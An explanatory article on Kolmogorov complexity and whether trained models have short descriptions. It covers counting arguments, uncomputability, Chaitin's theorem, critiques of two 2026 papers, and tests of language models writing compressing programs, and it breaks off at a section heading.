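# Kolmogorov complexity and whether useful programs and trained models have compact descriptions

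## What is Kolmogorov complexity, and what would it mean for a model to have a short description?

Kolmogorov complexity measures the amount of information in a single object, such as a text, a picture or a computer file. It is the length, in bits, of the shortest computer program that produces the object and then stops. A short program can produce a long but regular object, so that object has low complexity. An object without any pattern has no program much shorter than itself. The idea is the foundation of algorithmic information theory, a branch of computer science and mathematics. Grünwald and Vitányi (2008), in *Algorithmic Information Theory*, credit it to Ray Solomonoff (1960 and 1964), Andrei Kolmogorov (1965) and Gregory Chaitin (1966), who reached it independently and with different motives.

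Claude Shannon's older information theory instead measures the average number of bits needed to transmit messages from a source with known probabilities. A source that can send only two messages carries at most one bit per message in Shannon's sense, even if both messages are long and patternless. Kolmogorov complexity is defined for an individual object, without reference to a source.

Kolmogorov complexity is a natural tool for thinking about trained neural networks, the programs behind chatbots and image generators. A network consists mostly of a very long list of numbers, adjusted by an automatic procedure rather than written by hand. If the list, or the behaviour it produces, has a much shorter description, the network is compressible in principle. Otherwise, every complete account of it must be long.

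### Programs, machines and K(x)

A program, in this theory, is any string of bits that a computer can run. The computer has to be a universal machine: a fixed computer, or programming language, that can run any program, given enough memory and time. Python, C and LISP all qualify. Write U for the chosen machine and U(p) for what it prints when it runs program p and halts. The Kolmogorov complexity of a string x is then

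K(x) = min { length of p in bits : U(p) = x }.

Any data that the program needs must be inside p and counts towards its length. Running time does not count, so a program that takes a billion years is as good as one of the same length that takes a second. The usual definition also requires each program to mark its own end, so that the machine can detect where to stop reading. Some papers drop that requirement and write C(x) for the result, which differs from K(x) by an amount that grows only with the logarithm of the length of x. No program can compute K(x) for every x, but upper bounds are easy to find, because K(x) is at most the length of any program that prints x.

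Three strings, each a million symbols long, show how much Kolmogorov complexity can vary. The first is a million alternating bits, 010101 and so on. The 18-character (144-bit) Python command `print("01"*500000)` prints it, followed by a line break. Longer strings of the same kind need only slightly longer programs, because only the number in the command grows, and writing a number n takes about log₂ n bits. Programs can be even shorter in more compact languages. *Binary Lambda Calculus*, an online introduction to a minimal programming language, gives a 55-bit program that prints 65,536 ones. The standard compressor gzip needs 344 bits for the same output.

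A million digits of pi look random, and storing them digit by digit takes about 3.3 million bits. Yet in *Unbounded Spigot Algorithms for the Digits of Pi*, Gibbons presents a four-line Haskell program, under 200 characters long, that generates digits until memory runs out. Even with a few more characters to stop it after the millionth digit, the program takes less than 2,000 bits. The saving is much smaller for short stretches of pi. Stanford's *Computing Pi in C* analyses a 160-byte program by Dik Winter that generates the first 800 digits, which would take about 332 bytes to store directly.

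A sequence of a million fair coin flips almost certainly has no description much shorter than itself, because there are far fewer short programs than million-bit strings. Grünwald and Vitányi show that a string of n random flips has a complexity above n − k with probability at least 1 − 2⁻ᵏ. With n at one million and k at 20, the chance that a program shorter than 999,980 bits produces the string is less than one in a million. Strings with no substantially shorter description are called incompressible. Their complexity can't be far above their length either, because a program can always contain the string and print it. On the machine that Tromp (2006) built for exact calculations of this kind in *Binary Lambda Calculus and Combinatory Logic*, such a program is 4 bits longer than the string. If the program must also mark its own end, a later bound for the same language gives about 370 extra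 bits for a million-bit string.

### How much depends on the choice of machine

All these lengths are relative to a language, and it is possible to rig a language. Someone could build a machine that prints the whole of *Hamlet* on reading a single 1. The *Lecture notes on descriptional complexity and randomness* (2021) give this as the reason for care in the definition: too much information must not hide in the decoder. What keeps the problem within bounds is the invariance theorem. For any two universal machines, with complexities K₁ and K₂, there is a constant c such that

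|K₁(x) − K₂(x)| ≤ c for every string x.

The constant depends on the two machines but not on x. The proof uses an interpreter for machine 2 that runs on machine 1. Putting this interpreter in front of the shortest machine-2 program for x gives a machine-1 program for x, so K₁(x) exceeds K₂(x) by at most the length of the interpreter. Swapping the machines gives the same kind of bound in the other direction, though the interpreter may have a different length.

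The argument needs machines that can run another machine's program unaltered once the interpreter is in place. The *Lecture Notes on Algorithmic Information Theory* (2025) point out that not every universal machine can. The theory excludes, for example, a machine that requires every bit of a program to be written twice, which could still run everything but would double the length of every program.

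Exact figures for c exist for small languages. Tromp compared binary lambda calculus, in which every program is a function written in a fixed bit code, with combinatory logic, which builds all programs from two basic operations. *Binary Lambda Calculus* adds an interpreter for Brainfuck, a language of eight instructions. *Lambda Calculus in 383 Bytes* (Justine, 2022) presents an interpreter for binary lambda calculus that runs directly on ordinary PC processors under Linux.

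| Programs written in | Run on | Extra bits, at most | Relative to a 1,000-bit program | Relative to a million-bit string |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Combinatory logic | Binary lambda calculus | 130 | 13% | 0.01% |
| Binary lambda calculus | Combinatory logic | 617 | 62% | 0.06% |
| Brainfuck | Binary lambda calculus (byte version) | 829 | 83% | 0.08% |
| Binary lambda calculus | PC processor with Linux | 3,064 | 306% | 0.3% |

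For a thousand-bit program, the choice of machine can matter more than anything in the program itself, so it makes little sense to argue over whether one such program is 50 bits "simpler" than another. The same constants are negligible for a million-bit string. Large practical languages have larger interpreters. A ten-megabyte interpreter, or 80 million bits, would be too large for any claim about a ten-kilobyte program to mean much, but it would be less than a tenth of a percent of a 14-gigabyte file, a common size for a mid-sized language model.

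Grünwald and Vitányi conclude from this that the theory is about how complexity grows with length, and that saying only that a string has complexity b is "not very meaningful". Tromp instead fixes one very small machine and calculates with it. His interpreter for binary lambda calculus, written in binary lambda calculus, takes 210 bits, while the universal Turing machine that Roger Penrose wrote out in a popular book takes 5,495. A small machine leaves little room for hidden information, though nothing in the mathematics singles it out as the right one.

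The *Hamlet* machine is consistent with the theorem because any interpreter for it has to contain *Hamlet*, which makes c large. The same applies to a programming library that includes a trained network. If the library counts as part of the machine, the network can be described in a few bytes, but that description can't be used without the library.

### Help from outside, and descriptions in two parts

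The conditional complexity K(y|x) is the length of the shortest program that outputs y when given x as input, not counting the length of x. For example, a corrected edition of a book has high complexity by itself but low complexity conditional on the earlier edition, because the program only needs to add a list of corrections. K(x|x) is a small constant, while K(y|x) is about the same as K(y) when x is irrelevant to y. K(y|x) never exceeds K(y) by more than a constant, because a program can ignore x.

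Many descriptions also have two parts, a rule and the details that the rule does not determine. Grünwald and Vitányi give the example of astronomical observations. The laws of gravity, with a few measured quantities, account for most of what the telescope records, and a list of measurement errors accounts for the rest.

A biased coin allows an exact calculation. Suppose a coin that favours heads comes up heads 900,000 times in a million flips. The rule is "a string of a million bits of which 900,000 are ones", and stating it takes a few dozen bits on top of a fixed program. About 2 to the power 469,000 strings obey the rule, so picking out the right one takes an index of about 469,000 bits. The total is less than half the length of the string, and for nearly all strings with that many heads no description does noticeably better. In general, for any finite set S that contains x,

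K(x) ≤ K(S) + log₂|S| + c,

where K(S) is the cost of the rule and log₂|S| the cost of the details. A rule can be too loose: the set of all million-bit strings is very cheap to describe and leaves everything to the index. It can also be too tight, as when S contains only x and the "rule" is simply x over again. Good rules lie in between, where the total is as small as possible and the rule itself is no longer than it needs to be. Splitting a description in this way need not make it longer. According to *Meaningful Information*, the shortest description of any object can take the form of a machine followed by a program for that machine.

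### A trained network is already a program

A neural network does a large amount of simple arithmetic in a fixed order. Each of its units, or neurons, multiplies the numbers it receives by other numbers, called weights, adds up the results, and applies a simple function to the sum, such as one that replaces negative values with zero. The architecture specifies how many units there are, which ones feed which, and what function each applies. Training keeps the architecture fixed and gradually adjusts the weights until the outputs fit a large collection of examples. The trained model consists of the architecture and a file of weights. In a language model, the input is a stretch of text, and the output is a probability for every word or word fragment that could come next.

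A trained network can be written as a program. Textbooks often treat its weights as real numbers with endless decimals, but a computer stores each one in a fixed number of bits, often 16. Code that reads the weights and carries out the arithmetic, followed by the file of weights, forms a string of bits that a universal machine can run.

The code for a language model takes up far less space than its weights. Karpathy (2026), in *microgpt.py*, fits the complete algorithm for training and running a small language model into one Python file of about 200 lines that uses no outside libraries, and treats everything else in such systems as a matter of efficiency. The weights of a model with 7 billion parameters, at 16 bits each, take up 112 billion bits, or 14 gigabytes.

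Karpathy's file also illustrates conditional complexity. It contains the training procedure, and a training run with fixed random choices repeats exactly on the same kind of computer. If we take the training text as given, without counting its length, the file therefore describes the trained weights, even if they look patternless.

### Weights, function and approximate behaviour

Every trained model has at least one program, the one its developers run. How much shorter another program could be depends on what that program has to reproduce.

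In the strictest sense, a model has a short description if a short program prints its exact weights, θ. The weight complexity of the model, K(θ), is the length of the shortest such program. Compressing the weight file losslessly gives an upper bound on K(θ), because the compressed file and the decompressor together print the weights.

A user of the model sees only its outputs, not its weights. The function complexity, K(f), is the length of the shortest program that gives the same output as the model on every input. This program may contain no weights and need not resemble a neural network, but it must reproduce every quirk and error in the model's outputs, including the effects of rounding.

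Most practical purposes don't require an exact match. A model's approximate complexity is the length of the shortest program that matches it to within a stated error on a stated distribution of inputs (which inputs occur and how often). Lossy image compression similarly gives up some accuracy for a shorter description. In an example from Grünwald and Vitányi, someone sending a picture of rain over a poor connection can transmit the fact that it is rain and let the receiver place the drops at random.

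The three quantities have a fixed order:

approximate complexity ≤ K(f) ≤ K(θ) + c.

The left-hand inequality holds because a program that matches the model exactly also matches it to within any permitted error, so the shortest approximate description cannot be longer than the shortest exact one. The right-hand inequality holds because the shortest program that prints θ can be turned into a program for f by adding a fixed piece of code that runs it, collects the weights and applies the architecture to any input. The extra length c is the size of that code, which depends on the architecture but not on the weights. Another introduction to the field, also titled *Algorithmic Information Theory*, lists the general principle as "information non-increase": K(f(x)) ≤ K(x) + K(f) for any computable function f, so processing an object adds no more information than the function itself contains.

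In the other direction there is no such guarantee, as a toy network shows. Its inputs are two whole numbers, a and b, and its output is the larger of them. Write r(z) for the function that leaves z alone if it is positive and otherwise returns zero. Three units are enough, because

r(b − a) + r(a) − r(−a)

equals b when b is larger and a when it is not. Now add 1,000 pairs of redundant units. Both units in a pair receive the same incoming weights, which someone has chosen by flipping coins. One unit's result then enters the output with a random weight and the other's with the negative of that weight, so the two cancel on every input. With two incoming weights and one outgoing weight per unit, at 16 bits each, the redundant units add 96,000 bits to the file. Half of these can be worked out from the other half. The remaining 48,000 are pure coin flips, and almost certainly no program much shorter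 than 48,000 bits prints the weights.

The function, meanwhile, is still "output the larger of two numbers". Justine lists a program in binary lambda calculus for the smaller of two whole numbers, in that language's own number format, and it is 66 bits long. One for the larger should not need many more. (Short is not the same as readable, and few people could say what those 66 bits do by looking at them.)

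The excess in K(θ) comes from the particular weights, and some other weights for the same architecture would produce the same behaviour without it. Given a short program for f, a computer could go through every possible weight file in order, test each on every possible input, and print the first that always agrees with f. With 16-bit weights and inputs of limited size the search is finite, though for a real model it would not finish within the lifetime of the universe. Since running time does not count, the search program is a valid description of the weights it finds, and its length is K(f) plus a constant. So the simplest weight file that produces a given behaviour is about as complex as the behaviour. It does not follow that training finds a file nearly that simple.

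Allowing some error can shorten the description further. Suppose b is the larger number in 99 of every 100 cases the toy network receives, and an error rate of 1% is acceptable. Then "output the second number" is good enough, and Tromp's code for that function is six bits, 000010. But if a and b are equally likely to be the larger, the same program is wrong about half the time. A figure for approximate complexity therefore means little without the allowed error and the input distribution, and it does not limit what the short program does on inputs outside that distribution.

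## Why can almost no string or program be compressed?

A program prints at most one string, and there are more strings of any given length than there are shorter programs, so at least one string of each length has no program shorter than itself. For example, there are eight three-bit strings, from 000 to 111, but only seven shorter bit strings (the empty string, 0, 1, 00, 01, 10 and 11). Even if all seven were programs that printed different three-bit strings, one of the eight would have no shorter program.

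### Counting the short programs

There are 2^m bit strings of length m, so the number of bit strings shorter than n − k is

1 + 2 + 4 + … + 2^(n−k−1) = 2^(n−k) − 1.

There are fewer than 2^(n−k) programs shorter than n − k bits, and each produces at most one string. So of the 2^n binary strings of length n, fewer than one in 2^k has a program more than k bits shorter than itself. *An incompressibility theorem for automatic complexity* (2019) gives the proof in this form and credits it to Solomonoff and Kolmogorov.

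The proof's only assumption about the machine is that each program has a single output, so the bound holds on every machine, without the constant c that comes with most statements about K(x). The bound also overcounts the compressible strings, since many short bit strings never halt or print something of the wrong length when run as programs. There are even fewer short programs if each must mark its own end, because if 0 is a complete program, no other program can begin with 0. *Lecture Notes on Algorithmic Information Theory* proves the exact limit, known as Kraft's inequality: the sum of 2^(−length) over all such programs is at most 1.

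Fewer than one string in 2^10, or 1,024, can be compressed by more than 10 bits, whatever the strings' length. *Around Kolmogorov complexity* (2015) uses a threshold of 7 bits, which already rules out more than 99% of strings. Compressing a one-megabyte file, which has 8 million bits, by more than 1% means saving more than 80,000 bits. Fewer than one such file in 2^80,000, a number with 24,083 digits, can be compressed that much.

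Extra information doesn't make more strings compressible, as long as it is chosen before the string is drawn. *Average-Case Complexity of Shellsort*, an analysis of a sorting method, states this in terms of conditional complexity. For any string y, the same tiny share of strings has a short program that reads y, even if y is a library of all the software ever written.

A program is a string of bits, so the counting argument applies to programs too. In a practical language most bit strings are ungrammatical, so valid programs can be compressed somewhat. The same analysis of sorting gives the count for any finite set A. Given A, all but one in 2^k of its members need at least about log₂|A| − k bits, so for most of them an index into A is close to the shortest description. If 2^600,000 of the million-bit strings are valid programs in some language, each of them has a description of about 600,000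 bits, and hardly any has a much shorter one.

All of this concerns the text of a program, and what the program computes can be far simpler. In a language with one-byte instructions, one of which means "stop", one in 256 programs of any length begins with that instruction and does nothing. Nearly all of these programs have incompressible texts, but they all have the same trivial behaviour. So the share of programs with simple behaviour need not shrink as programs get longer. To count behaviours, we have to count the functions that programs compute instead of their texts.

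### Shannon's count of functions

Claude Shannon gave that count in 1949 for Boolean functions, which take n yes-or-no inputs and return a yes or no. A function's truth table lists its answer for each of the 2^n combinations of inputs. Each answer can be yes or no, so there are 2^(2^n) different functions, which is 256 for three inputs and about 4.3 billion for five.

A circuit computes such a function with gates, each of which combines two signals into one. There are 16 kinds of two-input gate. In a circuit with n inputs and S gates, each gate takes its two signals from at most n + S places, so the number of different circuits is at most

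(16 × (n + S)²)^S.

Let S be 2^n/(3n). For eight or more inputs, the expression is then less than 2 to the power (2/3) × 2^n, while the number of functions is 2 to the power 2^n, so there are far too few circuits to compute most functions. With 20 inputs, fewer than one function in 2^349,000 has a circuit of 17,476 gates or fewer.

More careful counting roughly triples that number of gates. *Separating Circuits* (2021) reports that almost all functions need about 2^n/n gates, and that no function needs many more because of a construction Oleg Lupanov published in 1958.

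| Inputs | Rows in the truth table | Possible functions | Gates for a typical function, roughly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,024 | 1.8 × 10^308 | 100 |
| 20 | 1,048,576 | a number with 315,653 digits | 52,000 |
| 100 | 1.3 × 10^30 | a number with about 4 × 10^29 digits | 1.3 × 10^28 |

A truth table for n inputs is a string of 2^n bits, and a circuit that computes it is a description of that string. Writing down a circuit with S gates takes about log₂ S bits per gate, so a circuit with 2^n/n gates takes about 2^n bits. *On the Incompressibility of Truth With Application to Circuit Complexity* (2025) concludes that circuits of this size give essentially no compression of the table.

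Almost every Boolean function still needs a very large circuit when the gates are more powerful. The AND and OR gates in the University of Waterloo course notes *Boolean Circuits* can take any number of inputs, much as the units of a neural network add up many signals at once. A counting argument in the notes shows that almost every function of n inputs still needs at least 2^(n/2)/4 gates, or about 280 trillion for 100 inputs. Quantum circuits have continuously adjustable parts, so the number of possible circuits is infinite. But circuits of a given size can compute only a finite number of functions, and *Quantum Analog of Shannon's Lower Bound Theorem* (2023) counts these to prove that almost all Boolean functions need exponentially large quantum circuits as well.

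A black-and-white picture of ten by ten pixels has only a hundred yes-or-no inputs, but a typical function of such pictures takes about 10^30 bits to describe. The weights of a 7-billion-parameter model take up only about 10^11 bits. Any function that a model of that size computes is therefore a rare exception among the functions of its inputs, though its weight file may still be as incompressible as any other weight file of the same size.

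### Seiller's succinct algorithms

Seiller (2026), in *Mathematical Informatics*, applies the count to algorithms. The paper defines an algorithm as a finite graph, a set of points joined by arrows, in which each arrow is labeled with the name of an operation. A program implements the algorithm if we can obtain it by replacing every arrow with a program for the named operation and joining these programs at the points. For instance, Euclid's method for finding the greatest common divisor of two numbers has a step that takes the remainder of a division. One program may find the remainder by repeated subtraction and another by long division, but both implement the same algorithm.

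Seiller then asks which programs have an algorithm much smaller than themselves. For any function f where f(n)/n tends to zero as n grows, a program P admits an f-succinct algorithm if it implements some algorithm of size at most f(size of P). With f(n) = √n, a program of size one million would need an algorithm of size 1,000 or less. Proposition 2 states that the proportion of programs of size n that admit f-succinct algorithms tends to zero as n grows. Seiller calls this "immediate from standard counting arguments" and gives no separate proof. He treats a succinct algorithm as a strong form of explainability for a neural network, and infers that we should not expect "generic parameter configurations" of large networks to have one.

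The definition of implementation is too permissive for Proposition 2 because it lets us replace an arrow in an algorithm with any program. Every program P therefore implements the algorithm that has two points and a single arrow labelled "do everything", since the whole of P can replace that arrow. Once f(n) exceeds this algorithm's tiny size, the proportion in Proposition 2 is 100%. Giving the labels a meaning doesn't fix this by itself, because Seiller puts no limit on which operations a data structure may contain, and one of them could be the function that P computes.

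A fixed procedure that turns each algorithm into one program closes this loophole. Seiller mentions a "fixed implementation procedure" when connecting succinct algorithms to Kolmogorov complexity, though not in the definition itself. With sizes in bits, there are fewer than 2^(f(n)+1) algorithms of size f(n) or less. The procedure turns them into at most that many programs, out of about 2^n, so the proportion does tend to zero. Because the procedure fixes the programs for the individual operations in advance, nobody can hide P inside a label, just as nobody can hide *Hamlet* in a machine chosen in advance.

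This repair makes the notion narrower than the everyday one. Merge sort, another of Seiller's examples, sorts a list by splitting it in two, sorting each half and merging the results. The graph doesn't specify which half to sort first. A fixed procedure has to make such choices in advance, so if a programmer chooses differently, the procedure doesn't produce their program, although it plainly implements merge sort. We could let the procedure read a list of choices along with the algorithm. The count then applies to the two together, so for almost all programs, the algorithm and the choices take up about as many bits as the program. Together they form a two-part description, in which "do everything" is far too loose a rule.

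Seiller's inference about networks also concerns their weights rather than their behaviour. Take a network ten units wide with a single output unit, where every unit, including the output, replaces negative sums with zero. If all the weights are random and equally likely to be positive or negative, then in about one case in 2,048 the ten weights and the constant feeding the output unit are all negative, and the network outputs zero for every input, however many layers it has. The weights θ are almost certainly incompressible, but "always answer zero" completely describes the function f. Proposition 2, once repaired, is a sound theorem about K(θ) for random weights, but it puts no such limit on K(f).

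### What "most" means

A larger difficulty for the inference is that "most" counts every program of a given size equally, as if programs were written by flipping coins. Programmers don't work that way. *Design Constraints for Nanometer Scale Quantum Computers* makes a similar point about hardware, where the circuits in real processors are far smaller than Shannon's figure because people build them out of modules.

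Training doesn't sample uniformly either. It usually starts from random weights, then adjusts them to fit the examples. Computers commonly generate the "random" starting weights by expanding a short seed. If the seed has 64 bits and everything else is fixed, there are at most 2^64 starting files, and if the training run repeats exactly, at most 2^64 trained ones. A 7-billion-parameter model has 2^112,000,000,000 possible weight files. A statement that is true of nearly all of them can therefore be false for every file that training can produce.

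Only a tiny fraction of strings can be compressed, but that fraction still contains an enormous number of strings. Among million-bit strings, 2^999,000 begin with a thousand zeros, and each of these has a description nearly a thousand bits shorter. There are more than enough compressible strings to include every program that anyone has written or will write. Useful programs could also be as incompressible as coin flips, since the counting argument allows both possibilities. By the version of the argument for finite sets, their compressibility depends on how many useful programs there are. If 2^900,000 of the million-bit programs were useful, most of these would need about 900,000 bits. If only 2^1,000 were useful, any one of them could be identified with about 1,000 bits plus a description of the set.

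### What follows for a particular program

We can apply the count to a single file only if we know something about where the file came from, such as that coin flips produced it. We can also infer something about a file's source from how well it compresses. If an ordinary compressor takes more than 1% off a one-megabyte file, we can rule out coin flips, because the chance of their producing a file that compresses so well is below one in 2^80,000. If the compressor fails, we can conclude little, because the file may have a pattern that the compressor doesn't look for. Most compressors would fail on a million digits of pi, for example.

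The counting argument also doesn't identify any particular string or function as hard. In circuit complexity, the lower bounds proven for specific functions are far below the size that almost all functions need. *A Little Derandomization Goes a Long Way* (Chukhin, Gajulapalli and colleagues, 2026) gives 3.5n gates, minus a small correction, as the best proven lower bound on circuit size for functions of n inputs that a fast algorithm can compute. Another paper from the same month, *A (17/7-o(1))n Circuit Lower Bound for Binary-Encoded 3-SAT* (2026), cites a bound of about 4n. For 100 inputs, 4n is about 400 gates, compared with the 10^28 that a typical function needs.

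The comparison is a little unfair, since a function with a fast algorithm can't need an exponential circuit. But the known bounds are hardly better for E^NP, a much larger class that allows exponential running time and instant answers to certain hard search problems. Until 2026 nobody had proved that any function in E^NP needs more than a fixed multiple of n gates. Then OpenAI found a faster algorithm for 3-SAT, a standard problem in logic, which implies a bound proportional to n√(log n). Chukhin and colleagues list the next step, n log n, as an open problem.

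## Can anyone find the shortest description, or prove that none is shorter?

Almost every Boolean function needs an enormous circuit, yet nobody can prove this for a particular function. Almost every string likewise has high Kolmogorov complexity, but here theorems rule out a general way to compute or prove it. No program can compute the complexity K(x) for every string x, and each formal system has a limit above which it can't prove that any particular string's complexity lies.

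### Why no program can compute K(x)

The proof comes from a puzzle that Bertrand Russell published and credited to G. G. Berry, a librarian at Oxford. The puzzle concerns "the smallest positive integer not definable in under sixty letters". Only finitely many phrases have under sixty letters, so some positive integers have no such definition, and one of them must be the smallest. But the phrase itself has 57 letters and seems to define that integer. In English, we can blame the contradiction on the vague word "definable". The proof makes the word exact by replacing phrases with programs.

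Suppose a program P could read any string x and report K(x). We could then write a second program, V, that works as follows:

1. V goes through all strings, shortest first, in alphabetical order within each length.
2. For each string x, V uses P to find K(x).
3. V prints the first x for which K(x) is greater than 2,000,000, and stops.

V must eventually stop, because there are infinitely many strings and only finitely many programs of two million bits or fewer. If P takes a million bits, V consists of those bits, a loop of perhaps a few thousand bits, and the number 2,000,000, which takes 21 bits to write. So V is barely longer than a million bits, yet it prints a string that no program of two million bits or fewer can print. This contradiction means P can't exist. Making P larger doesn't help, because we can raise the number in step 3 to twice the size of P, and writing the larger number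 takes only a few more bits.

Rough estimates fail for the same reason. Suppose a program F computes a guaranteed minimum for each string x, meaning a number that is never above K(x). If we replace P with F in V, the argument shows that F can never output a number much larger than its own length in bits. Such a program, if it were ten megabytes long, could guarantee at most about 80 million bits, even for a string of a trillion coin flips. No program can always estimate K(x) to within a factor of two either, because half of its estimate would be a guaranteed minimum, and these minimums would grow without limit.

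For upper bounds, by contrast, a computer can run all programs side by side, a few steps at a time, and record the shortest one that has printed x so far. The recorded length never increases, and it eventually reaches K(x). But nobody can tell in general when this has happened, because some shorter programs will still be running. Any of them might later print x or run forever, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no general method can tell which programs will stop.

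### Chaitin's theorem

No single program can calculate K(x) for every string x, and in 1974 Gregory Chaitin published a limit on what can be proved case by case. It applies to any formal system that is consistent and can reason about programs. A formal system is a set of axioms and rules so explicit that a program can check every proof. Each such system has a constant such that, for any L above it, the system cannot prove "K(x) > L" for any string x.

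The proof again turns a search into a short description. For any number L, a program can go through all proofs in the system, stop at the first one that proves "K(x) > L" for some x, and print that x. The program needs a fixed number of bits for the proof checker and the search, plus slightly more than log₂ L bits for L. When L is large enough, this total is less than L. If the system contained such a proof for that L, the program would find one and print its x, so K(x) would be less than L even though the system had proved K(x) > L. The system could also retrace the program's run step by step to prove that it prints x, so the system would contradict itself.

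If a program that searches for and checks a system's proofs takes a million bits, the system can't prove that any string has a complexity above about 1,000,100 bits. Flipping a coin 112 billion times, enough to fill the weight file of a 7-billion-parameter model, almost certainly produces a string with a complexity close to 112 billion bits, but the system can't prove that its complexity is even one percent of that. Adding "this string is incompressible" as an axiom doesn't avoid the limit, because the axiom contains the string and so makes the search program about as long as the string.

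The theorem also covers trained networks. Nobody can prove a large lower bound on K(θ) for a particular weight file. The same is true of the function complexity K(f) and the approximate complexity, because neither exceeds K(θ) by more than a constant, so a large lower bound on either would give one on K(θ). A short description of a model, if someone finds one, can be written out and tested. The claim that a model has no short description can only rest on indirect evidence, such as knowing that coin flips produced part of the file. (Shane Legg later carried a limit of this kind over to proofs about programs that predict sequences.)

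### Hasan's argument about safety proofs

Hasan (2026), in *Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity*, argues that Chaitin's limit also restricts proofs that AI systems are safe. Hasan encodes an interaction as a string x containing the system's input, its output and a policy, such as a rule against collisions, and uses P(x) to mean that the output complies with the policy. The main theorem is that for large enough n, a sound formal system (one that proves only true statements) can't prove any statement of the form "P(x) and K(x) > n". Hasan concludes that no fixed verifier can certify all compliant interactions of high complexity.

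The theorem is correct, but P(x) is irrelevant to it. Anyone who proves "P(x) and K(x) > n" has proved "K(x) > n", which Chaitin had already shown to be unprovable. The conclusion doesn't follow, because a verifier only has to prove P(x), not anything about the complexity of x.

Under the policy "the car's speed must not exceed 50 km/h", the record of an interaction may include a noisy camera image that no program can compress to less than millions of bits, but a verifier can certify compliance by comparing the recorded speed with 50 and ignoring the image. A fixed fraction of all possible records comply, as the paper's assumptions require, and the verifier can certify every one of them. The same holds whenever some program can decide whether a record x complies, because the steps of its run amount to a proof. The paper's remedy, attaching a proof to each interaction, also assumes that P(x)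 has a proof that a fixed checker can accept.

Proof has limits for properties that no program can decide, such as whether a program never stops. If a sound system could prove every true statement that a program never stops, we could find out whether any program stops by running it while searching for a proof that it doesn't, which Turing showed to be impossible. But high complexity isn't what makes such statements unprovable. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, a consistent system can't prove that a search for contradictions among its own theorems will never succeed, yet that search needs only a short program that runs a proof checker in a loop. A program that begins with "stop" and continues with a million coin flips is almost certainly incompressible, but a one-line proof shows that it is harmless because it stops immediately. A network with inputs of limited size and weights of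 limited precision can in principle be tested on every input, so every true claim about its outputs has a proof, though the proof may be far too long to write down.

### Short seeds and failed compressors

A version of K(x) with a time limit is computable. Kᵗ(x) is the length of the shortest program that prints x within t steps, where t depends on the length of x. A computer can find it by running every program up to the length of x for t steps and checking which ones print x. Restricting the programming language can also make the shortest description computable. *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* (2026) uses a class of 177,591 simple programs, such as "repeat the block 01", and a computer can test all of them against a given sequence. But there are about 2^1,001 programs of up to a thousand bits, so in practice it matters whether there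 is a faster method than trying them all.

Modern cryptography depends on there being no efficient method for finding short descriptions. A pseudorandom generator is a program that stretches a short random seed into a much longer string that no efficient test can distinguish from coin flips. Suppose a generator turns a 256-bit seed into a million bits, and its code takes 10,000 bits. Every string it produces then has a description of about 10,300 bits, roughly one percent of its length. Finding the seed by trial and error would require checking about 10^77 possibilities.

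If the generator is secure, an efficient compressor can't do better than trial and error on its output. By the counting argument, a compressor saves more than 20 bits on fewer than one in a million strings of coin flips. If it regularly saved that much on the generator's output, it could be used to tell that output apart from coin flips, which no efficient program can do if the generator is secure. The compressor therefore fails on strings we know to be 99% redundant, so its failure on an unfamiliar file is weak evidence that the file has no short description. The generators that expand a seed into a network's starting weights work similarly, though they are usually faster and not cryptographically secure. Compression tools for trained networks likewise give only upper bounds on the length of the shortest description.

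Nobody has proved that secure generators exist. They exist if and only if there are one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse. Liu and Pass (2020), in *On One-way Functions and Kolmogorov Complexity*, proved that one-way functions exist if and only if Kᵗ is "mildly hard" on average. This means there is a constant c such that every efficient algorithm, even a randomized one, gets Kᵗ wrong on at least a fraction 1/nᶜ of n-bit strings when n is large enough. The time limit t can be any polynomial at least slightly larger than n.

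The condition concerns exact values. By the counting argument, "about n bits" is a good estimate for nearly all n-bit strings, and it is badly wrong only for rare ones such as a generator's output. *One-Way Functions and Polynomial Time Dimension* (2024) mentions a later result that covers estimates: one-way functions exist exactly when it is hard on average to approximate the Kolmogorov complexity of strings drawn by some efficient process.

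### How well language models find short programs

None of these theorems prevents a clever search from doing well on strings with patterns that people care about. *The KoLMogorov Test* (Yoran, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) measured how well language models do this by giving each model a sequence of bytes and asking for the shortest Python program that prints it. The real data were 128-byte pieces of speech recordings, Wikipedia text and human DNA. The team also made artificial sequences by running random programs in a small language it had designed, so a program for each of these was known in advance.

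One of their examples is a 74-byte (592-bit) sequence with several runs of evenly spaced numbers. The compressor gzip can't shorten it, but a 320-bit program in the small language produces it. Of those bits, 181 list a patternless stretch number by number.

The table gives the percentage of programs that printed the right sequence. The last column is the size of GPT-4o's correct programs, after compression with gzip, divided by the size of the sequence compressed directly. A figure above 1 means the compressed program was longer than the compressed sequence.

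| Data | Llama-3.1-405B, correct | GPT-4o, correct | GPT-4o, size relative to gzip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speech, 16-bit | 35.6% | 69.5% | 1.34 |
| Speech, 8-bit | 15.0% | 36.4% | 1.43 |
| Speech, summary features | 29.6% | 83.8% | 1.33 |
| DNA | 24.8% | 50.3% | 1.73 |
| Wikipedia text | 6.5% | 54.2% | 1.94 |
| Artificial sequences | 33.3% | 44.7% | 1.65 |

Yoran and colleagues inspected a sample of the correct programs by hand and found that, on real data, more than 95% simply contained the input and printed it, sometimes in a roundabout way, so they compressed nothing. The models were also less accurate on longer inputs, even though gzip compressed those better. On 8-bit speech, as inputs grew from 16 to 128 bytes, the accuracy of Llama-3.1-405B fell from 47% to 14%, while gzip's savings rose from 3% to 38%.

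The low scores on real data are hard to interpret because nobody knows the length of the shortest program that outputs a given 128 bytes of speech. The artificial sequences are a fairer test, and GPT-4o failed on more than half of them. The team then trained an 8-billion-parameter model on a million pairs of artificial programs and their outputs. It solved 92.5% of new artificial sequences, with programs a little over half the size of gzip's output, but at most 0.1% of the real ones. It had learned to search for the patterns that its training programs produce, which are rare in speech and DNA.

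The prompted models are from 2024, so these scores are a poor guide to what models can do in late 2026. The next example is more recent and involves a much larger piece of text.

### A proof that became 155 times shorter

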